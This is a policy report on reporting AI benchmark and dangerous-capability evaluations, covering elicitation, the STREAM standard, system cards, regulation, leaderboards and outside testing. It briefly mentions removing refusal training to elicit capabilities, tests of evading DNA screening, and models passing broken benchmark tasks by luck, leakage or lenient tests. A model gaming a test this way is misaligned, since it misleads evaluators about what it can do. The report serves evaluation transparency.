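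| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning effort and the service that ran it | The same name can cover several versions, and some services cut replies short |
| Benchmark version, number of questions and any left out | Leaving out 23 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks created 4.6 points of uncertainty |
| Evaluation tool, its version and the full prompt | Tools with different methods can share a benchmark name |
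| Temperature, token limit and share of replies that reached the limit | A score near zero may mean that the model ran out of space |
| Rule for finding and marking answers, including any model judge | Strict and lenient rules can give very different scores |
| Number of attempts, counting rule and standard error | Pass@1 and pass@5 measure different things, and small leads may be luck |
| Who ran the test, when, and the source of any copied score | Copied scores may come from an older or different protocol |
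| Number of configurations tried and how the tester chose one | The best of ten results is probably partly luck |

The temperature often makes little difference, but it occasionally matters a lot and takes only a few characters to report. Random seeds, the numbers that software uses to make random choices repeatable, are on the coalition's checklist for developers but not on this one. A seed can help someone rerun a model on their own computer, but it can't guarantee the same answers from a hosted model.

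An agent test needs all eight items and five more:

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Scaffold and version, with its instructions and tools | Changing the scaffold can move a score by 10 points or more |
| Limits on steps, time, tokens and memory | An agent that reaches a limit usually fails the task |
| Internet access and any blocked websites | An agent may be able to look up the answer |
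| Number of timeouts, crashes and refusals, and how each counted | Testers can leave these out of the total or count them as failures |
| Average cost per task, and any other model that did some of the work | Equal scores can have different prices, and a fallback model may deserve part of the credit |

Cost belongs on the list because it can give readers a reason to choose between setups with the same score. In Batzner and colleagues' database, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% on CocoaBench, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, in both the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds. Codex cost about $0.70 per task and took a little over six minutes, while OpenClaw cost about $1.00 and took more than eight.

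Most of this can go in a linked settings file, with the rest in a footnote. For Model A, the footnote might read: "We tested Model A at Northgate Lab in March 2026, through OpenRouter at high reasoning effort, with one attempt at each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. The temperature was 1.0, and no reply reached the 64,000-token limit. We marked answers by letter and counted unreadable answers as wrong. The standard error is 3.0 points. We tried two prompts on other GPQA questions and chose one before this run. The prompt, software versions and marks for each question are in the linked file."

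## How should safety evaluations be reported when some details are dangerous?

Developers want their models to score high in a launch table, but in a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would usually prefer a low score, which they can cite as evidence that the model is safe to release. A badly run test can also produce a low score. GPT-5.4 scored near zero on SecEval when a token limit made every request fail. In a safety report, that score could have been mistaken for evidence that the model knew almost nothing about computer security.

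Developers have good reason to look for a mistake like this before a launch because it makes the product look bad, but in a safety test it makes the product look safe. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, but a full account of what they tried could help an attacker.

### How hard the testers tried

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines on elicitation in 2024. The aim is to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, not just what it does now. This matters because someone might steal the model and train it further, and many users may find better prompts than a few testers did.

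Testers start by giving the model good tools, a good scaffold and some basic training in following instructions. They then study its failures on a set of practice tasks and sort them into three kinds:

- *Spurious failures* are easy to fix and reveal little about ability. Examples are refusals, crashes and a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea.
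- *Tradeoffs* are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but one that never checks will miss its own mistakes.

The testers reduce all three as far as they reasonably can on the practice tasks, then run the actual test. Real failures count against the model, but if a failure is spurious, the testers have to fix the problem and try again, or count the attempt as a success.

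Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, and the testers find 15 refusals and 10 crashes among the 70 failures. Counting those 25 attempts as successes would raise the score to 55%. Fixing the problems and rerunning the 25 attempts would give a score between 30% and 55%. A report that gives only the 30% score could badly understate what the model can do.

METR also lists warning signs. For example, if the score falls after the testers exclude or rerun some attempts, the testers may be gaming the test. In the final report, the testers should explain why the model failed each task and declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. Another team can later check that declaration by trying to beat the score. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet followed them in a full evaluation.

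### What a current system card reports

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

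Refusals would have lowered some of the scores, so Anthropic ran those tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, with the training against harmful requests removed. This is good elicitation, but removing safeguards can damage a model. Anthropic warns that poor calibration, such as presenting guesses as facts, may be worse in the helpful-only version that its experts used. Poor calibration is one of the reasons it concluded that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic saw some of the same problems in the release version, which supports its conclusion, but readers can't tell how much the choice of version affected the experts' ratings.

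Anthropic no longer bases its argument about CB-1 on low scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 on them notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. It did poorly on a test of evading DNA order screening, but Anthropic doesn't find this reassuring because the marking could reject valid answers and accept useless ones.

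Anthropic therefore treats the model as having CB-1 abilities and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low, so readers need to know how well those safeguards work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting how well safeguards perform on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, and how often they block harmless requests.

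For CB-2, the effort put into elicitation still matters a great deal. In one automated test, Anthropic gave the model a million tokens and two hours of tool use to solve an RNA-design problem, while human participants had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but suggests that elicitation may have been weak in this test. It estimates that the humans had two to ten times the resources, based on prices of $50 for a million tokens and $150 to $250 for an hour of a specialist's time.

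Comparing wages with token prices measures effort only roughly. The post's other suggestion, to publish how the score changes with a larger token budget, would be more informative, because a flat score would mean the budget didn't matter.

A reader also needs to know what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold but asked what higher score would have met it.

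The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment, credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI with strong external testing.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list for full credit, as these examples show:

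| Group | Example of the minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | One sample question and answer, with dangerous parts removed | Whether the sample is typical of the test |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of questions | Size of the full test and how the testers chose a subset |
| Elicitation (3) | Outline of the prompts, sampling method, tools and scaffold | Prompt examples if possible, token and time limits, temperature, any training data |
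| Performance (3) | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs |
| Baseline (5) | Number of human participants and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation (5) | What results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for also including all or most of the extra detail. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so all 28 rarely apply to a single test.

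The standard is based on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, who also co-wrote the standard. The three lead authors each expanded the checklist separately, then merged their versions. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final draft to grade two real reports, which helped the authors find wording that readers might interpret in different ways.

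STREAM measures only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. It also counts only what is in the report itself. Anthropic's September card refers readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of its CB-1 tests, and those descriptions would earn no credit. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from assembling the method from several documents. It also means that a low grade doesn't prove that the developer kept the information secret.

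### Grading real reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any report, even in part. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have changed its conclusions.

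The reporting on individual tests scored lower than this combined total. The o3 report met or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude Opus 4 report's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Each report included information the others lacked, so the developers could have improved their reports a lot by copying one another. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its VCT results but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

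The VCT also shows how the choice of format can hide progress in a dangerous ability. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But anyone who relied on the 59% scores would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

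The missing expert scores also matter. Reed and colleagues added them to Google's chart, which then showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. The comparison makes the model look better than it should on the VCT, because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, and the reports appeared before the standard existed. The graders sent their grades to the companies for comment and acknowledge that others could reasonably grade some items differently. Their results describe reporting in spring 2025, and they think it has become more detailed over time. But they chose reports that were among the most detailed available. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison from that July, includes an entry with minimal details and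 no numerical results.

### Withholding dangerous details

McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. For example, a developer that has found an effective way to stop its model from refusing requests shouldn't publish the method, but an institute can read it and confirm that the testers used it properly. The report then loses no marks for the omission.

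Most of the information doesn't need this treatment. The number of runs, the token limit and the experts' qualifications won't help anyone make a weapon. A sample question may need only a few words removed, such as the name of a virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already recommended this in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) also recommends that developers report their methods in full when they use public benchmarks.

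Harmless details can be very useful to outsiders. The LessWrong review could question the RNA-design test only because Anthropic had published the token and time limits.

A statement from an independent body is useful only if the body explains what it did and didn't check. In a report on a group of OpenAI models, SecureBio said it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated person. Readers can see the limits of the assessment without learning how to get around the safeguards.

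For Mythos 5.1, the LessWrong review found no sign that an outside body had checked Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological risks, although METR had tested the model for autonomy risks. Outside specialists built some of the biological tests and took part in others, but this is different from reviewing the private evidence and saying publicly whether it supports the conclusion. The review cites a SecureBio report on an earlier Anthropic risk assessment as an example of how an outsider could do this.

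Developers can also explain what kinds of material they removed. Anthropic redacted the published version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models, and included a section on the scope of the redactions.

### Who did the checking, and on what terms

When readers rely on an outsider's statement about an evaluation, they have to trust the outsider instead of the developer. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) covers what readers need to know about that outsider. It recommends reporting six kinds of context and explaining the choices, assumptions and limitations behind them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues drew these from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They then graded 20 existing reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

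| Context | What to report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What the test covers, and when its results will be out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | How the test works and what its scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Which version the auditors could use, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
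| Review | Independent checks, a contact for corrections, a plain summary | 1.10 |

The reports described the tests much better than the people who ran them. Only three gave any information about integrity, and that information mostly concerned people hired for human comparisons, not the auditors. All seven reports from independent testers, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, scored zero on this item. A zero doesn't mean the testers had conflicts of interest, but developers decide whether outside testers get access to their models, so readers should know who paid for the work and whether the developer could veto the findings.

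Like elicitation, a tester's access and time affect what an evaluation finds. A tester with two days and a model that refuses most questions will probably find fewer dangerous abilities than one with two months and a helpful-only version. Thirteen of the 20 reports didn't state the testers' access or resources. None listed changes, such as further training, that would make its findings out of date.

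A three-point scale can't capture much detail, and the scores don't measure the quality of the audits. A report gets full marks for the part on outside review even if it had none, as long as it states this and explains why.

### Rewriting a bare claim

Suppose a developer writes: "Model A scored below the expert baseline on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, so it does not provide expert-level help." Readers can't judge this claim, because the model may have missed the baseline by one point or refused half the questions. With invented numbers, a better version might read:

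"We gave Model A 120 multiple-choice questions about why routine laboratory procedures fail. The appendix has a typical question, with one name removed. We tested the release version and a version trained not to refuse. The no-refusal version scored higher, averaging 48% over five runs (95% interval: 42% to 54%). Fifteen biologists with doctorates averaged 66% (58% to 74%). They had eight hours and internet access, but no AI tools."

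"The model had web search and 50,000 tokens per question. Doubling the token limit raised its score by one point. In a typical run, it refused three questions and ran out of tokens on two. Counting all five as correct would give 52%. Before the test, we told an independent institute that a score above 55% would lead to further testing. We have withheld our prompts and training data, but the institute has read them. Its statement is below, along with who paid for its work. Our safety team had ten days to consider the results before release."

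A reader can now see that the model was 18 points behind the experts, and still 14 points behind if every refusal and cut-off answer counts as correct. The token limit probably wasn't lowering its score. If the model had scored 65%, the original sentence would still have been true, but it would have offered almost no reassurance.

The new version also drops the conclusion that the model doesn't provide expert-level help. Multiple-choice questions about routine procedures can't establish that by themselves, because a model might do poorly on them and still help with planning or finding research papers. The developer would need other tests to support the broader claim, and an explanation of how the combined results support it.

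### Trade secrets and launch deadlines

Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable, because a technique that improves a model's performance on a test may also improve the product. Reed and colleagues suggest this is one reason no report fully described its elicitation. Sharing the details with an independent body works here too, because it can keep trade secrets as well as dangerous ones.

Secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out the basic settings, though. Anthropic already publishes them for Humanity's Last Exam, where it wants to do well, and a rival would learn little more from the same details about a safety test.

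A more serious objection is that reporting takes work. Developers write these reports under pressure to launch, and Staufer and colleagues admit that extra paperwork could burden small organisations and urgent evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work with a three-page template. Developers can describe their usual elicitation once and list only the exceptions for each test. Many of the criteria take just a few sentences to address.

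Running new experiments costs much more than adding sentences to a report. In one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for a test of up to eight hours, which would total as much as $24,000 before bonuses. But STREAM doesn't require a human baseline. A developer can instead explain why it didn't run one and offer another comparison.

STREAM also calls for reporting how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A team with only two days may not have time to write a thorough report, but it can easily disclose how long it had. If it has time for only a little more, it should report the model version, the limits, the number of refusals and crashes, and what it did to raise the score. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the test.

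## Who could bring about fuller reporting?

Fuller reporting depends on persuading or forcing developers to publish the details they now leave out. Governments can pass laws, leaderboard operators can reject incomplete entries, outside testers can run the tests themselves, and large customers can ask for the details before they buy. All four groups had made some progress by December 2026, but a developer could still publish a score at a model's launch without explaining how the test was run.

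### Government guidance

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests called NIST AI 800-2. Its practices are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the main audience as technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. Three of the practices cover reporting:

- *Uncertainty:* testers should publish standard errors or confidence intervals with their scores.
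- *Details and data:* testers should explain how they ran the test and consider publishing the result for each question. The draft lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.
- *Qualified claims:* testers shouldn't stretch a score beyond what the benchmark measures.

Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft also treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model may find the answers online.

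In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University support these practices but want testers to report reliability as well as accuracy. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. Their reliability measure combines how consistently a model performs across runs, how well it handles changes such as reworded instructions, and how well it predicts its own failures. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

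Suppose two agents each complete 70% of ten tasks on average. Agent A completes the same seven tasks every time and always fails the other three. Agent B has a 70% chance of completing each of the ten on every attempt. A company could give Agent A the seven tasks it can do and leave the other three to its staff. It couldn't rely on Agent B for any of the tasks in this way, because Agent B has only a 17% chance of completing a given task five times in a row. The two agents have the same average score, so a reader can tell them apart only if the tester runs each task several times and publishes the results for each task.

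The Princeton researchers also consider transcripts essential for judging whether an agent is safe to use. In transcripts from tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these mistakes from harmless formatting errors.

NIST took comments on its January draft until the end of March and apparently had not issued a final version by early December. The International Network's July guidance still links to the draft. NIST's list of updates from its AI centre doesn't include a final version, but this is weak evidence because the list omits the draft too. NIST has meanwhile started on other documents. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offered draft templates in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating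 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November on measuring "uplift", the extent to which AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Comments on that draft close in February 2027.

Canada's guidance is broader because it applies to all kinds of tests and everyone who runs them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets a minimum of five items to report: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. If a model judged the answers, the tester should give the judge's version and prompt and explain how far people checked its marking. The tester should also state when the questions were written, because some correct answers change over time, such as who is prime minister of Canada.

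ISED recommends matching the level of detail to the reader. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material, and the developer may need the full findings to fix weaknesses. ISED also recommends keeping a large part of each test set private, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training data.

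The Canadian minimum doesn't include the number of configurations the tester tried. Under the International Network's guidance, however, a tester who adjusts the protocol between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Those records would show whether a reported score was, for example, the best of ten.

All this guidance is most useful to testers who already want to report well. A developer that prefers a vague score can ignore it.

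### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on any model that could pose the most serious risks. The report describes the risk evaluations and their results, and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more.

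Random samples are valuable because a developer can't pick the most flattering answers. Five samples may be too few to reveal an occasional fault, but they would probably show one that affects most of the test, such as SecEval's five-token limit.

The Code also sets standards for the evaluations themselves. The International Network notes that they must demonstrate internal validity (the result doesn't come from a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility (others can repeat the result).

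The Code is less precise about outside testers. It calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They warn that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time.

The Code's main weakness for ordinary readers is that developers send the full Model Report to the regulator but have to publish only a summary, and only if that is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

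California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires public reports. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and details that would threaten public safety or security, but they must describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

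SB 53 has more force than any of the guidance, but it requires much less detail. A developer can summarise a test's results without giving the temperature, the token limit or the number of attempts. The law also focuses on catastrophic risks, so the coding and science scores in a launch table mostly fall outside it.

### Leaderboards that refuse incomplete scores

A leaderboard operator doesn't need a new law to demand a protocol. It can make a complete settings file a condition of entry:

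1. The operator publishes a list of required fields, such as the model version, scaffold, limits and number of attempts.
2. The developer submits these with the score, the mark for every task and, for agents, the transcripts.
3. A program rejects submissions with missing fields and recalculates the score from the marks.
4. The operator reruns a random sample of tasks with the submitted settings.
5. The settings file appears beside the score.

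Most of the software already exists. The program that checks records for Every Eval Ever could do the third step if an operator required more fields.

The reruns needn't cost much, but a small sample can detect only large exaggerations. Rerunning 20 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks once each would take 20 attempts instead of the usual 452. If the model's true score is about 75%, the sample's standard error would be roughly 10 percentage points.

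Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would mainly document the benchmark's quality by showing how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, and what the benchmark's makers did to stop answers leaking into training data. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for any group of tasks that is cleaner than the rest.

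The history of SWE-Bench Pro shows why a second score would help. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, when it retired SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI audited the public tasks, had five software engineers review each task it flagged, and found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It then withdrew its recommendation. By then, the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

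If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because it had seen the solutions or because the tests accepted bad code. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. If OpenAI had published which tasks were broken, anyone with the developer's result for each task could calculate that score, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI released only the overall finding.

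A good leaderboard would require both a settings file, to show how a developer ran the benchmark, and an audit trail for the benchmark itself, because a settings file wouldn't have revealed SWE-Bench Pro's faults.

Leaderboard operators can impose reporting rules only on developers who want to be listed. A strict operator may lose entries to a more relaxed one, and a developer can publish its score in its own launch table instead. Ganhotra wants scores on internal benchmarks to meet the same standard, but there is no leaderboard operator to enforce it. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its private "Expert-SWE" benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it had built or checked the tasks.

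### Outside testers at launch

Under a proposal from May 2026, an outside organisation would produce launch scores instead of the developer. At least a week before a release, the developer would give the organisation access to the model and choose the benchmarks. The organisation would use a standard method and publish the results on launch day. If the developer also wanted a test in its own scaffold, the organisation would report both scores, which would largely settle the dispute over standard scaffolds.

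Under this plan, nonprofits specialising in fields such as coding or biosecurity would do the testing. Companies, governments and donors would pay for it, so that no tester depended on a single funder. The companies would have no seats on the testers' boards. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on common settings for public benchmarks and publish a joint report.

The proposal has precedents in car safety and accounting. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first attacked the programme and complained that no car could get the top rating, but Volvo got it five months later. Carmakers now take part voluntarily because good ratings increase sales. In the United States, the Great Depression eventually led to common rules for company accounts, and after more scandals Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee auditors.

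Both comparisons have limits. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, but before a launch only the developer can supply the model. Whoever tests the model also has to check that customers will get the same version, which is difficult. American law requires companies listed on the stock market to have their accounts audited, while an AI developer can decline outside testing.

Letting developers choose the benchmarks is probably the proposal's biggest weakness. A developer could leave out every test its model does badly on, and the published scores would still be accurate. Testers could prevent this by running a fixed core set of benchmarks on every model and letting the developer add to it.

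So far, developers have become more open about safety than about launch scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

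Access to a company doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will publish anything useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. The two sides might never agree on what to test, or the company might be able to veto the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

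Some secrecy is reasonable, but a company shouldn't be able to advertise an independent assessment while blocking the release of its conclusions. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

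Outsiders also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A benchmark score with its full protocol is much easier to check than a claim that a model is "acceptably safe", which no single test can settle. Another tester can run the same 198 questions with the same settings and see whether they reproduce a claimed 77%.

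Governments can also do the testing. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, and PYMNTS reports that it will start with models that process both images and text. Such a programme doesn't depend on developers for funding, but it needs enough money and access. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023 recalls that its small evaluation team lacked both the money and the access it needed.

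### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Outside testers have often had to either send their questions to a developer's servers or get the developer to hand over the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that receives the questions could keep them and use them in training, but the weights are among its most valuable secrets.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a way round this in August. Google DeepMind worked with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons, to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. The test ran in a protected part of Google's cloud, where Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

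1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
2. A cloud computer opens an *enclave*, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's operator can't read.
3. The hardware issues a signed certificate that identifies the exact software running in the enclave.
4. Each side checks the certificate. If the software is the version they agreed on, they send the enclave the keys to unlock their files.
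5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
6. Only the output that both sides agreed to release leaves the enclave.

Google had previously relied on contracts and on promises not to log the questions. An enclave protects the evaluator much better, because the evaluator can check the software before releasing anything. But the evaluator still has to trust the hardware, and in this pilot Google also ran the cloud.

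The announcement doesn't name the benchmarks or give any scores, prompts or sampling settings. It refers readers to a technical report for the method and findings. The pilot shows that two organisations can run a test without revealing their secrets to each other, but the public still needs a normal report to understand the result.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic found possible faults in DeepSWE's hidden tests by reading its model's failed attempts. A developer in a double-blind test can't do this, so the evaluator alone has to look for broken questions, cut-off replies and marking errors. The evaluator could publish the number of each, along with a few retired questions, without revealing the rest of the test.

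An enclave could also help outsiders check that customers get the model the tester examined. The software could calculate a hash of the weights during the test. If the developer later ran the public version in an enclave too, an outsider could compare the two hashes.

### Who benefits from a vague score?

Developers gain from ambiguous reporting because it lets them pick a flattering protocol without readers noticing. For example, publishing the best score from eight equally good configurations on GPQA-Diamond can add about 3 points through luck alone. If readers see only the scores, a rival with an equally good model loses customers by planning a single run and publishing the result.

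In theory, competition could solve this problem. Suppose three developers would score 80%, 70% and 60% under the same careful protocol, and buyers know the three scores but not which developer has which. Buyers would expect 70% from any developer that stays silent, so the best one gains by publishing. They would then expect 65% from the other two, so the 70% developer gains by publishing too. Buyers can then work out that the last one would score 60%. Economists call this *unravelling*.

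Market pressure leads to fuller reporting only if buyers notice when information is missing and assume the worst. At present, a launch table with no protocol looks much like one with a full protocol, so developers lose very little by omitting it. A developer might still choose openness if it expects to lead under a standard method, or if it is too little known for buyers to trust an unexplained score. A company that submitted to outside testing could also make its rivals look evasive, but one company would have to be willing to go first.

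Large customers could get developers to report more fully sooner than individual readers could. A government department could refuse to consider any benchmark score without a settings file and the marks for each question. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law, including the rules on government purchasing, already provides the authority for more rigorous evaluation. NIST has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies choose AI systems. A purchasing rule wouldn't bind anyone else, but a developer that had prepared the files for one customer could publish them at almost no extra cost.

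Compulsory reporting has its own problems. If a regulator fixes the scaffold and settings, developers can train their models to do well in that setup, and scores may rise faster than performance in other software. Developers can also comply without giving useful information, for example by writing "default" in the temperature field. ISED warns that overly rigid rules may encourage gaming or hold back new methods.

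Rules that name specific benchmarks can quickly become outdated. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for five months, while NIST's voluntary guide was apparently still a draft after ten months. A law requiring SWE-Bench Pro scores could have taken effect after OpenAI, the benchmark's main supporter, had stopped recommending it.

Legislators can largely keep reporting rules from becoming outdated by requiring developers to disclose their protocols and leaving the choice of benchmarks to testers, who can change them more quickly. Euro NCAP has updated its crash tests many times and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. A duty to publish the token limit and the share of replies that reached it would remain useful after today's benchmarks are no longer used.
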